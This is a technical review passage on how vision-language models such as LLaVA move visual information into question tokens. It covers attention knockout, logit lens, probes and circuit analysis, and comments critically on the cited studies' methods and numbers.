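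Here, i is the position that attends, and j is the position it attends to. Researchers block the flow of information from the picture to the question by putting the question's tokens in the target set and the visual tokens in the source set.

Zhang and colleagues describe the same direction in words, but their two mask equations use the indices inconsistently. In the causal mask equation, s is the position that attends. In the knockout equation, s belongs to the source set, so the formula would stop the picture from attending to the question. The causal mask already does this, so the knockout would change nothing. Since they report large effects, their experiments must have followed the description in words.

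Blocking a link also increases the weight of the remaining links. Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into 67%, 24% and 9% of the attention. If researchers block the highest-scoring position, the other two receive 73% and 27%. A change in the answer can therefore come from both the missing information and the extra weight on the other positions.

Zhang and colleagues measure the effect as a relative change in the probability of the original answer:

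change = (p after knockout − p before) / p before × 100%

A fall from 0.80 to 0.32 is a change of −60%. Knockout tests whether a link is necessary, which complements causal tracing's test of whether a restored value is sufficient.

### Two transfers from the picture to the question

Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments on LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose backbone has 40 layers. They chose six types of question from GQA, a dataset of questions about the objects in photographs and how those objects relate.

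| Type | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChooseAttr | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | 1,000 |
| ChooseCat | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | 1,000 |
| ChooseRel | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | 964 |
| CompareAttr | What is common to the bike and the dog? | 570 |
| LogicalObj | Are there either women or men that are running? | 991 |
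| QueryAttr | In which part of the image is the dog? | 1,000 |

All of the answers are visible in the photographs. The researchers selected question types on which LLaVA was more than 80% accurate and analysed only the items it answered correctly. Their results describe how LLaVA reaches a correct answer but can't show where the process fails when it makes a mistake.

The researchers blocked each link in nine neighbouring layers at a time, moving this window through the model. When they stopped the question from attending to the picture, the answer's probability fell by an average of about 60% with the window centred on layers 0 to 4. There was a second drop near layer 10, which averaged about 21% for four of the question types and was smaller for CompareAttr and LogicalObj.

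These layer numbers are approximate because each window spans nine layers. A window centred on layer 4 covers layers 0 to 8, and one centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14. On ChooseAttr, the researchers also tried windows of 1 to 15 layers and found the same two drops, which gradually merged as the window grew.

The drop from blocking layers 0 to 8 is surprisingly large, because the 31 later layers still had full access to the picture. Those layers may depend on visual information that has already reached the question. Some of the drop could also occur because blocking produces vectors unlike any the model produced in training. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest adding activation patching to knockout studies, to test the routes under conditions closer to the model's ordinary operation.

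To see which parts of the picture caused each drop, Zhang and colleagues separated the patches that overlapped an object named in the question from the rest. Most of the early drop came from blocking the other patches, while most of the drop near layer 10 came from blocking the object's patches. They conclude that LLaVA first transfers general information about the whole image to the question, then details of the relevant objects.

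The evidence is better for the object-specific transfer. An object often covers a small part of a picture, so blocking all the other patches usually removes many more links than blocking the object's patches. That alone could explain a larger early drop. Near layer 10, however, blocking the object's patches did more damage, which the number of links can't explain. Earlier work also suggested that patches with unusually large vectors hold information about the whole image. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test without these patches, about three per picture, and found the same pattern.

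The early transfer is broadly consistent with the first-layer attention contributions that Basu and colleagues measured, because the bottom edge of a photograph, which visual tokens 540 to 576 cover, often lies outside the object in question. But Zhang and colleagues did not block those tokens separately, so we can't tell from their experiment whether they cause the early drop.

Zhang and colleagues also compared attention and MLP layers by setting their outputs to zero at the question's positions, nine layers at a time. After each run, they converted the final vector at each question token into its ten most probable words and measured their overlap with the words from an ordinary run. Removing MLP outputs from the first layer onward reduced the overlap by about 90%, compared with about 60% for attention outputs. At the last layer, the reductions were about 25% for MLP outputs and 10% for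 attention outputs.

The researchers connect this result with earlier evidence that MLP layers store facts. The result is indirect support at best, because the test measured changes in the words associated with the question's tokens, not whether the model still gave the same answer. Zhang and Nanda's warning about the first MLP layer in GPT-2 models may also apply.

### From the question to the last position

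Once the question's tokens contain visual information, attention still has to move it to the last position. Blocking attention from the question to the last position lowered the answer's probability for all six question types, by up to about 30% on ChooseAttr. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers. Blocking attention directly from the picture to the last position had little effect, apart from a slight drop on QueryAttr.

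Each test blocked a link in only nine of the 40 layers, so the last position could still attend to the question in the other 31. The figure of 30% therefore does not mean that the question supplies only 30% of the information. The differences between links are more informative than the size of any one drop.

Which words supply the information depends on how the question ends. In ChooseAttr and ChooseCat, the two options usually come last, as in "wood or metal", and the last position depended mainly on these options, which had already collected information from the rest of the question in lower layers. In ChooseRel, the options come in the middle of the sentence, and blocking the correct one lowered the probability of the right answer much less. This is consistent with the causal mask, which prevents those options from drawing on the words after them. Blocking the wrong option raised that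 probability, which suggests that the two options compete at the last position.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked how the answer formed across layers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to vectors from earlier layers to see which words those vectors make most likely. In the middle layers, the probability of the correct answer in lower case, such as "wood", rose from almost zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the type of question. It then fell back towards zero as the probability of the capitalised version, "Wood", rose in later layers. The two spellings are different tokens, so the model appears to determine the answer's meaning before its written form.

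If most of the visual information has left the visual tokens by the middle of the network, the later layers shouldn't need those tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the visual tokens from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B. Accuracy stayed the same on six sets of visual questions, and the model took about 40% less time to run. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on the probability of one answer word. The finding also has practical value because this model had an average of about 2,022 visual tokens per question but only 11 question tokens.

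### Other models and knowledge questions

Zhang and colleagues repeated the knockouts on three smaller LLaVA models. They found the same overall route from picture to question to last position in all of them, with some exceptions:

- In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the early drop was much smaller, and the patches outside the object transferred less information.
- In Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B, blocking the whole picture produced only one visible drop. The order of the two transfers appeared only when the researchers separated the object's patches from the rest.
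- The same Llama-based model had no lower-case stage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it produces a line break before the answer, which may prompt a capital letter.

The four models have the same vision encoder and similar training data, so they are a narrow test of how general the route is. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) compared two model families on recognising and locating objects. In both families, a very small number of attention heads accounted for most of the effect. Those heads were mainly in early-to-middle layers in LLaVA-1.5 but in middle-to-late layers in InternVL-3.5, which uses a different encoder and a Qwen3 backbone. The layer numbers from LLaVA may therefore not carry over to other models, even if the order of steps does.

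Unlike the answers to the GQA questions, the answer to the Space Needle question is not visible in the picture. Zhang and colleagues left such questions out of their main experiments but tested two sets that require outside knowledge, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA. They found the same two transfers to the question, followed by a transfer to the last position. The route is therefore relevant to factual recall. Knockout can show whether a link matters, but not whether the link carries the tower's appearance, its name or the city. Researchers have to patch in the vectors of identified people or places to tell these apart.

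The researchers also replaced each picture with detailed captions and gave them to Vicuna, LLaVA's original text-only backbone. Information again moved from the question to the last position in the middle layers. But the last position also took information directly from the captions in lower layers, which it barely did with pictures. The backbone therefore seems to have a direct route for written descriptions that it uses much less for visual tokens.

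### Measuring information layer by layer

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tested the route with a different kind of measure. In each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, they averaged the vectors of all the visual tokens and, separately, the vectors of all the question's tokens. They then estimated how much the two averages reveal about the answer and divided the total into four parts:

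I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

V is the visual average, L is the question average and Y is the answer. R is redundant information, which either average supplies by itself. U_V is information available only from the visual average, and U_L is information available only from the question average. S, or synergy, is information available only when the two are combined. For example, if the visual average encoded only where the objects are and the question average encoded only which objects to compare, neither alone would be enough to answer the question.

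On the same six types of GQA question, U_V was highest around the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and then declined. U_L rose sharply from about layer 19 and made up about 82% of the total at the end, ranging from 48% for ChooseCat to 97% for QueryAttr. The curves for the two models had an average correlation of 0.96. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models convert visual information into the question's representation and do most of the later work there.

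This appears to fit the route that Zhang and colleagues found, but the name "language-unique" for U_L can be misleading. It refers to where the information is, regardless of where it came from. This measure counts as language both a question token that has collected visual information and a token that allows a good guess without the picture.

To test whether U_L was mostly visual information that had moved into the question, Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the question to the picture in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. If it was, U_L should have fallen sharply. Instead, it rose by between 3.8% and 9.5% in three types of question and fell by no more than 3.3% in the others. They interpret the increases as compensation for the blocked attention. A more cautious reading is that U_L can be high with very little visual information in the question, so the figure of 82% is weak evidence for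 a transfer.

They also predicted that U_V, synergy and total information would all increase after the knockout. All three did for ChooseRel and LogicalObj, but not for the other four types.

The numbers also need care. The abstract by Wu and colleagues states that synergy stays below 2%, but in their final-layer results it averages 1.28 out of 22.28 bits, or about 6%, and it is at least 2% for every type of question. They also report 13.6 bits for LogicalObj, although a yes-or-no answer can contain at most one bit. That limit would not apply if Y were the model's numerical score for the right answer, and the paper defines Y both as the answer and as this score. Wu and colleagues advise caution about absolute values, because averaging, compression and statistical approximations all affect the estimates.

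### Video and sound

Sound and video test the route more broadly because they add new kinds of input and many more tokens. Suharitdamrong and colleagues report that *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) found that visual information in video models reaches the prediction through language tokens. They extended the test to models that also take sound, working mainly with Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and repeating the analysis on its 7B version and on two sizes of Video-SALMONN2 Plus.

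Their main benchmark, AV-SpeakerBench, has multiple-choice questions about people speaking in videos, each with four options. Many questions use one sense to identify a moment and the other to supply the answer. For example, one might ask what a man says just before he puts on a red jacket. The researchers used windows of seven layers and analysed only the questions the model answered correctly.

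Blocking attention between video frames in the early-to-middle layers harmed answers to almost every type of question. Blocking attention between parts of the soundtrack had little effect, probably because the audio encoder had already combined them. Links between sound and video mattered most for recognising speech and detecting whether someone was speaking, both of which require the model to match the two closely.

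After that, the route resembled the one in LLaVA. Information from video and sound moved to the question in the middle layers, then from the question to the last position in late layers. Neither video nor sound had an important direct link to the last position. Questions about visible events drew mainly on video, while questions about speech drew on both.

The researchers then discarded the video and audio tokens after layer 26 of 36, and removed the question's tokens, except the answer options, after layer 29. Accuracy on speech recognition fell from 50.3% to 49.8%, and accuracy on visual recognition stayed at 46.6%. Processing the prompt took about 9% less time. Some of the other tasks are less informative because the model's accuracy was already close to chance. For example, it scored 26.4% on counting speech events, where random choice among four options would give 25%.

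Suharitdamrong and colleagues note that a study of video captioning, *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar et al., 2026), reported a different pattern, with sound and vision coming together mainly in deep layers. They suggest that attention sinks could create this appearance, but accept that captioning may use a different route. In their own experiments, the model predicts a single answer letter, whereas a model writing a caption produces many words and could attend to the video again at each one.

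### When the question is not the last stop

The question collects visual information in LLaVA partly because of its position in the sequence. Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested a different order with AV-Odyssey, a benchmark that mixes separate pictures and audio clips with text. In some questions, the model has to match a sound to one of four pictures, and in others, a picture to one of four sounds. The four candidates came first, followed by the question, the item to be matched and the option letters.

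With this order, information took two parallel paths to the last position. It flowed from the candidates and the question through the reference item, and from the candidates through the option letters. The probability of the right answer fell when the researchers blocked information from the correct letter to the last position, and rose when they blocked it from the wrong letters, much as it had when Zhang and colleagues blocked the wrong option in LLaVA.

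The reference item in these tests was itself a picture or a sound, so information does not have to collect in text. The causal mask is a plausible explanation. If it is right, information could take a different route when the question comes before the picture, even in the same model.

Answer options had a similar role in a study of video descriptions, *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The study applied knockout to Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B, and cites *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2025) among earlier uses of the method on multimodal models. It used 100 videos and 4,800 pairs of Italian sentences. In each pair, one sentence described the video correctly and the other contained a small error about space, time or cause. For example, a girl might hand over a pizza after cutting it in one sentence and before cutting it in the other.

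The researchers blocked attention to the video from one part of the prompt at a time, and then from particular kinds of words. They found that visual information entered mainly through the two candidate descriptions and much less through the instruction to choose between them. Nouns were important for linking the descriptions to the video, while verbs mattered more when the descriptions differed in the order of events.

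Testa and colleagues applied each block to every layer at once, then used the logit lens to compare the two sentences at each layer. This design can identify which words need access to the video but not which layers transfer the information, because the scores show only where a preference appears when every layer is already blocked.

Their results on time are also harder to interpret than those on space and cause. Qwen2.5-VL was right on 77% of the temporal pairs when it chose between the letters A and B. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities it gave to the full sentences, as the knockout analysis required, accuracy fell to 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. LLaVA-OneVision fell from 73% to 44%. For spatial and causal pairs, the two methods differed by no more than three percentage points. Testa and colleagues suggest that the models may prefer certain time expressions,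 such as "before", whatever the video shows. A knockout effect on the temporal pairs could therefore reflect this preference as well as a failure to follow the order of events.

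## What do the visual tokens carry inside the language model?

To find out what information travels along the links that knockout identifies, researchers try to interpret vectors from the middle of a run. They can convert a vector into words with the model's own output matrix (the logit lens), train a small classifier on such vectors (a probe), or look for text vectors that resemble it. These methods can give different readings of the same vector.

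### Reading one patch

The logit lens treats an intermediate vector as if it had already reached the end of the model. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the calculation in two steps, slightly simplified here:

logits = U · h(i, ℓ)

p(v) = exp(logit of v) / Σ over all words of exp(logit)

U is the output matrix, with one row per vocabulary token, and h(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ.

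Suppose a patch shows the top of the Space Needle against the sky. In this toy example, vectors have two numbers, the vocabulary has four words, and the patch's vector is (0.5, 1) at layer 5 and (3, 1) at layer 25.

| Word | Row of U | Logit, layer 5 | Probability, layer 5 | Logit, layer 25 | Probability, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tower | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 28.7% | 3.5 | 73.5% |
| sky | (0.2, 1.4) | 1.5 | 47.3% | 2.0 | 16.4% |
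| the | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 13.5% | 1.5 | 9.9% |
| cat | (−1, 0.5) | 0 | 10.5% | −2.5 | 0.2% |

At layer 25, the lens gives "tower". The result at layer 5 is ambiguous because the vector may contain little information about the tower, or may encode the tower in a form that U doesn't decode, since training fitted U to the last layer.

A probe is a classifier that predicts a label, such as "tower" or "no tower", from a vector without using the output matrix. Researchers train it on labeled vectors from many pictures. They can probe for anything they can label, including which person or place a picture shows. If the probe works on new pictures, the vectors contain something that distinguishes the labels, but this could be something that often appears with towers, such as a skyline.

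### Where object information sits

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested which visual tokens LLaVA-1.5 needs to name an object. They used photographs of everyday scenes in which LLaVA named a small object correctly but failed after they covered it with noise. This excluded objects the model could guess from their surroundings.

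The researchers then restored the original photograph and replaced selected visual tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 other pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

| Tokens replaced (average number) | Describing the picture | "Is there a …?" | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's patches (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object's patches and their neighbours (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
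| Tokens that a gradient method rated most important (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random tokens (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Tokens with unusually large vectors (3.1) | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Information about an object is mostly in the object's own patches and the patches around them. The surrounding patches probably matter because the vision encoder mixes information between patches. Tokens with unusually large vectors made little difference.

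Neo and colleagues report a dataset of 4,318 images, but they may have used only about 40 to test LLaVA-1.5 on the first two tasks. Nearly all their percentages for those tests are exact multiples of 1/39 (71.79%, for example, is 28/39). When they replaced the object's patches and the neighbouring ones in a second model, LLaVA-Phi, they found the same pattern, with losses of 83%, 86% and 96%.

Neo and colleagues also used attention knockout to test Basu and colleagues' suggestion that the last visual tokens summarise the picture. They stopped the bottom row of visual tokens from attending to the rest of the picture, and LLaVA's accuracy on a set of 100 questions stayed the same, even when they did this in every layer. The backbone therefore doesn't need to build a summary in those tokens to name an object, although the vision encoder could still have put one there.

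When Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the object's visual tokens and their neighbours to the last position in every layer, LLaVA lost about a third of its correct answers. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, who blocked windows of nine layers, had found almost no direct transfer from the picture to the last position. The number of layers does not fully explain the difference, because Neo and colleagues still found an 18% loss with a window of ten. Another possible reason is that they started the model's reply with "It is a", so the last position had to produce the object's name.

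### Evidence for late alignment

When Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaVA's visual tokens, the later layers often produced words that described each token's image patch. One patch of a patterned sweater produced "swe", "cross" and "diam", probably the start of "diamond". This surprised them because nobody had trained LLaVA to predict words at visual token positions.

They measured the effect in 170 photographs with large objects. In the best layer for each photograph, the lens gave the object's correct name at 23.7% of the object's patches. The best layer averaged 25.7 out of 33, counting the input. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the lens gave the correct name at 6.5% of patches, and the best layer averaged 25.1 out of 29. These percentages understate how often the words were relevant, since "diam" doesn't count as a correct name for a sweater, but choosing the best layer for each photograph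 raises the percentages.

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they thought the logit lens would miss content in early layers. An SAE rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and each feature has a written description. They froze a CLIP encoder and the small language model Gemma-2-2b, then trained only one matrix to connect them. Because the language model was unchanged, they could use SAEs that other researchers had already trained on its text vectors.

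For each layer, they measured how much of the visual vectors the text features failed to reproduce:

E(ℓ) = average over visual tokens of ‖h(i, ℓ) − SAE(h(i, ℓ))‖²

Venhoff and colleagues also counted how many features were active and asked GPT-4o whether the descriptions of the strongest ones matched anything in the picture. All three measures settled at around layer 18 of 26. They concluded that visual vectors fit the backbone's text features only from the middle-to-late layers onward. Their model scored only 39.6% on GQA, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5, so a better-trained projection might align visual vectors with text features in earlier layers.

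### Does the delay belong to the model or the reading method?

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, argue that researchers had been comparing visual vectors with the wrong text vectors. The output matrix has one fixed row for each token, but a word's vector inside the backbone changes as it takes in the rest of the sentence. LatentLens compares visual tokens with words in context:

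1. Researchers run about three million short captions through the backbone and store word vectors from eight layers, with up to 20 examples of each vocabulary token per layer.
2. They take a visual token's vector from any layer and compare its direction with that of every stored vector, using cosine similarity, h · r / (‖h‖ ‖r‖).
3. They return the five closest words, together with the captions that contained them.

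For a patch of a church tower, one of the closest matches was the word "clocks" in a caption about a large tower with clocks.

Krojer and colleagues tested nine combinations of three encoders and three frozen backbones, plus six existing models. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words related to the patch or to something elsewhere in the picture. Its judgments matched human ones in 84% of 1,020 cases. Averaged over all 15 models and all layers, LatentLens gave a relevant word for 68% of visual tokens, the logit lens for 24%, and comparison with the input word vectors for 32%.

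| Study | Model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Output matrix | 23.7% exact object names, best around layer 26 of 33 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Frozen CLIP and Gemma-2-2b | Text features from the same layer | Alignment around layer 18 of 26 |
| Krojer and colleagues | Nine models with frozen backbones | Output matrix | Under 25% in early layers; 60–80% in late layers of models built on OLMo |
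| Krojer and colleagues | The same nine models | Words in context, from any stored layer | Mostly 60–85% in every layer |
| Krojer and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | Words in context, from any stored layer | 55–62% on average |

Most of the apparent delay in the nine controlled models comes from the reading method. Using the same models and the same judge for each method, Krojer and colleagues found relevant content in early layers where the logit lens had mostly missed it.

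Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens entering the backbone most resemble text vectors from later layers, often layer 8 or 16, a pattern they call the Mid-Layer Leap. This also helps explain why Venhoff and colleagues found late alignment. They compared visual vectors only with text features from the same layer, so they would miss a match with a later one. The findings can both be true because the visual vectors differ from early-layer text but already resemble text that the backbone has processed further.

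Vector length may also have contributed to the early mismatch. In the models that Krojer and colleagues studied, visual vectors were often 10 to 100 times longer than text vectors. Cosine similarity ignores length, but squared reconstruction error increases with it. Nobody has tested how much this affected the results for Gemma.

Content can also be hard to read in late layers. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that in layers 26 to 28, the logit lens decoded image patches mostly as punctuation, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a component shared with text, the same method gave words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

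The captions LatentLens uses describe visible scenes, so its candidates are more likely to sound relevant than the word fragments and punctuation in a full vocabulary. This can't explain most of the result, because LatentLens gave a relevant word for only about 12% of visual tokens early in the projection's training. The paper's abstract describes most visual tokens as interpretable in all the models and layers, but the average was only 33–35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the content they found affects the model's answers.

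### What the keys and values encode

In each attention layer, a visual token has a key, which affects how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the transformed copy of its vector that other positions receive. When the picture comes first, the model can compute the keys and values once and store them for the rest of the run.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) uses six tasks to test what the stored values encode in three multimodal models, mainly LLaVA-OneVision 7B. The tasks include separating objects from their background, finding an object from a description, and matching points between photographs. The paper mostly compares the values directly, with no further training.

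The best values did better than the visual tokens entering the backbone on all six tasks, with accuracy in matching points, for example, rising from 36.9% to 46.1%. The backbone therefore makes some visual information easier to use, although the researchers reported only the best result from any head and layer. Performance at separating objects peaked at layers 14 and 15, then fell steeply. This decline is consistent with the better word readings that Neo and colleagues found in late layers, because locating an object's edges and naming it require different information.

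The original SigLIP encoder, before multimodal training, did better than the best values on three of the tasks. That training may have removed some visual detail or made it harder to read.

Some keys barely changed from one picture to another. They were common in early layers and reappeared in late ones. When Liu, Kamath and colleagues blocked text tokens from attending to them in the last ten layers, accuracy on a test of object hallucination rose from 78.1% to 81.2%. Blocking them in early layers made the model much worse. The researchers conclude that the late values probably contain artefacts. The experiment shows that attending to these keys in late layers hurt performance on the tests they used, but it doesn't identify what the values contained.

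### Errors despite available information

The model may answer wrongly even when the values contain enough information for the task. Liu, Kamath and colleagues tested this with questions about which of two pictures matched the art style of a third. The model answered 53.8% of the questions correctly. On another 33.3%, the model was wrong, but comparing the average values directly gave the right answer.

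That 33.3% includes some lucky guesses. With two options, guessing at random on the 46.2% of questions the model got wrong would give the right answer to about 23% of all questions. The result is still well above chance, and the values gave the right answer to about 81% of all questions. But the researchers chose a comparison suited to the task, whereas the model had to work out from the question what to compare.

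In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors models make even though the necessary visual information is available. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material and shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. Their probe used the logit lens to compare the ranks of possible answers, so the right word did not have to come first. For a yellow car, it measured how often "yellow" ranked above "red", "blue" and other colours at the car's patches, then combined the scores from all layers. A second probe tested whether the same patches identified the object as a car.

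The probes found both kinds of information in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for mistakes by the probes, the researchers also applied them to versions of the photographs in which the relevant object was harder to recognise. The lower bound is:

share of errors with information present ≥ 1 − P(probe finds nothing) / P(probe finds nothing in the obscured picture)

The bound assumes that the probe is at least as likely to detect nothing when the information is absent as when the picture is obscured. For LLaVA, the probe detected nothing in 15.6% of errors. If it detected nothing in, for example, 69% of the obscured versions, then at most 0.156 / 0.69, or about 23%, of the errors would lack the information. At least 77% would then contain it, close to the reported lower bound of 77.5%. The reported lower bound for Qwen was 61.0%.

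The researchers then increased attention to the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probes had found the information as when they had not, which supports the distinction. However, the probes used a human-drawn box around the object, while the models had to locate it themselves. The results also concern visible properties, so they don't show how often a model identifies the Space Needle but fails to recall its city. Veikherman and colleagues found that the layer at which visual information became available varied with the model and the property.

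### Attention to the right place

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, looked for unused information in attention patterns, using pictures in which people had marked the region containing the answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, deeper layers gave that region more attention than the rest of the picture, even when the model answered incorrectly. They found the same pattern in other model families and called it "seeing but not believing".

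Attention alone can't justify the name. A model might attend to a blurry price on a receipt without having enough detail to read it. The researchers also measured attention from the position that produces the answer, but Zhang, Yadav and colleagues had found that blocking the direct link from the picture to that position had little effect in LLaVA.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested whether the model could make better use of the region by converting attention from selected layers into a map and darkening the parts of the picture that received little attention. This increased the share of exact answers by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, and Gemma3-4B from 56.6% to 61.2%.

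LLaVA-NeXT-7B had the largest gain, 11.1 points, but the researchers made its maps with Qwen2.5-VL because they had trouble extracting LLaVA-NeXT's own attention. The gain is therefore not evidence that LLaVA-NeXT's attention had found the answer. Darkening the picture also changes what the vision encoder receives, so the gains could come from clearer visual tokens as well as from better use of existing ones.

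### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B on two grid games, a card game and navigation through simulated rooms. They also tested the model on separate questions about the pictures, such as how many holes a grid contained. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on these questions by up to about 11 percentage points, while training the model to imitate expert play did not improve it.

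The researchers trained probes at 11 stages to see what had changed. For the game with holes, a probe on the vision encoder's output consistently scored between 66% and 69%, while the score of a probe on layer 17 of the backbone rose from 81% to 92%. They conclude that the backbone learned to make better use of visual information that was already available.

All the backbone's information about the picture comes from the encoder, so any information at layer 17 about the number of holes must have been in the encoder's output in some form, despite the encoder's flat result. Training seems to have made this information easier for a small classifier to decode. Zhang, Liao and colleagues also note that the encoder's vectors may have changed even though its probe scores did not.

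Attention shifted only slightly. They measured it per token, where 1 is the average for the whole input. Visual tokens rose from 0.340 to 0.358, while text tokens fell from 2.698 to 2.660. To test whether a shift in this direction could improve answers, the researchers added a fixed amount to the attention scores of visual tokens in the second half of the untrained model:

A = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d + λM)

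M is 1 for visual tokens and 0 for text, and λ sets the strength of the change. Accuracy on the question about holes rose from 28.9% to 33.9%, and accuracy on the other three tasks rose by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The change adds no new visual information, so these gains support the idea that the untrained model was underusing the visual information it had. But the effect was small and not entirely specific to pictures. Adding the same amount to every token in the prompt, which doesn't favour the picture over the question, still raised accuracy on the holes question to 30.6%.

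## Do pictures and words use the same circuits?

Multimodal models often do worse on a task when the data comes as a picture than as text. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, solves 99.2% of two-number arithmetic problems in text but only 67.6% in images. The model might use different components for pictures and text, or the same components with poorer input from pictures. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Same Task, Different Circuits* by comparing the circuits for text and picture versions of the same tasks.

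A circuit is the smallest set of connected components that can carry out a task. Nikankin and colleagues count each attention head and each MLP neuron (one key in an MLP layer together with its value) as a component. They count the same head at two positions in the prompt as two components.

### How to find and check a circuit

Suppose the model answers "France" when given a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and asked which country the landmark is in. The researchers pair this prompt with a counterfactual one, such as a photograph of the Taj Mahal, for which the answer is "India". They measure the logit difference (LD), which is the pre-softmax score for "France" minus the pre-softmax score for "India".

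The direct way to test a component would be to copy its value from the Taj Mahal run into the Eiffel Tower run and see how much LD changes. A model has too many components for this, so the researchers estimate the effect of all of them together:

effect(u) ≈ |(a′(u) − a(u)) · average of ∂LD/∂a(u)|

a(u) is the activation of component u on the original prompt, and a′(u) is its activation on the counterfactual prompt. The derivative measures how quickly LD changes as the activation changes, and it is averaged over five inputs between the two prompts. If the activation changes by 0.5 from the original prompt to the counterfactual one and the average derivative is 2, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

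The researchers average these effects over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring components as a candidate circuit. They check it on new prompts by giving every component outside the circuit its counterfactual value:

faithfulness = (LD_circuit − LD_none) / (LD_full − LD_none)

LD_full comes from the ordinary model, and LD_none comes from a run in which every component has its counterfactual value. Suppose LD_full is 5 and LD_none is −3, which is negative because the model now prefers "India". If the circuit alone gives an LD of 3.6, its faithfulness is (3.6 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6.6 / 8, or 82.5%.

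For each task, Nikankin and colleagues used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. These circuits averaged 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for pictures. The researchers expected picture circuits to be larger because a picture takes up more positions.

### Five tasks in two formats

The team built five tasks, each with a text version and a picture version. In the counting task, the model sees either a list such as "book tree book cup" or an image of objects, and has to count one type. The ordering task asks for the colour of an object in a row, and the sentiment task asks whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. For factual recall, the model gets the name or photograph of an athlete, musician or landmark and must give the sport, instrument or country. The team removed photographs with obvious hints, such as a ball in a basketball player's hands.

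The table gives the percentage of correct answers for text, then for pictures.

| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3 / 70.9 | 99.2 / 67.6 | 86.8 / 74.2 | 73.5 / 68.1 | 97.4 / 92.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.3 / 66.1 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 98.3 / 69.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.3 / 73.4 | 99.0 / 87.5 | 76.1 / 46.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

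Pixtral did better with pictures than with text on counting and colour ordering, so text is not always easier. The factual recall scores for text and pictures also come from different sets of subjects. The text version included only names that fit a fixed number of tokens, which left between 416 and 454 questions per model, while the picture version had 1,265. If the shorter names belong to more famous people and places, that could explain some of the gap in factual recall.

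All three models are adapter models, but they learned from pictures at different stages. According to Nikankin and colleagues, Gemma-3's backbone learned from pictures from the start, while Qwen2-VL's began as a text-only model. Testing both helps show whether separate circuits appear only when developers add vision late.

### Different components, similar functions

Nikankin and colleagues divided each circuit into three parts by position. The data positions contain the picture or the equivalent text, the query positions contain the question, and the answer position is the last token of the prompt. For each part, they divided the number of components the two circuits share by the number found in at least one of them. They then rescaled this ratio so that 0% is the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes and 100% is a perfect match.

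The overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the answer position. The average across models and tasks was 18%. The low overlap at the query positions is surprising because the model reads nearly the same question in both versions. Gemma-3 also had largely separate circuits, even though it learned from both images and text from the start.

The overlap figures may make the circuits look more separate than they are, because the text and picture circuits differ in size. For factual recall, the text circuit in Qwen2-VL covered 2% of components and the picture circuit covered 8%. Two circuits of those sizes can overlap by at most 25%, even if the smaller one lies entirely inside the larger one. The rescaling does not correct for this. The limit at the query and answer positions depends on how many components each circuit has there.

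A model may also have several circuits that are each sufficient for the same task. Comparing circuits found from two halves of the same set of text prompts would help show how much of the difference between picture and text circuits comes from the change of format.

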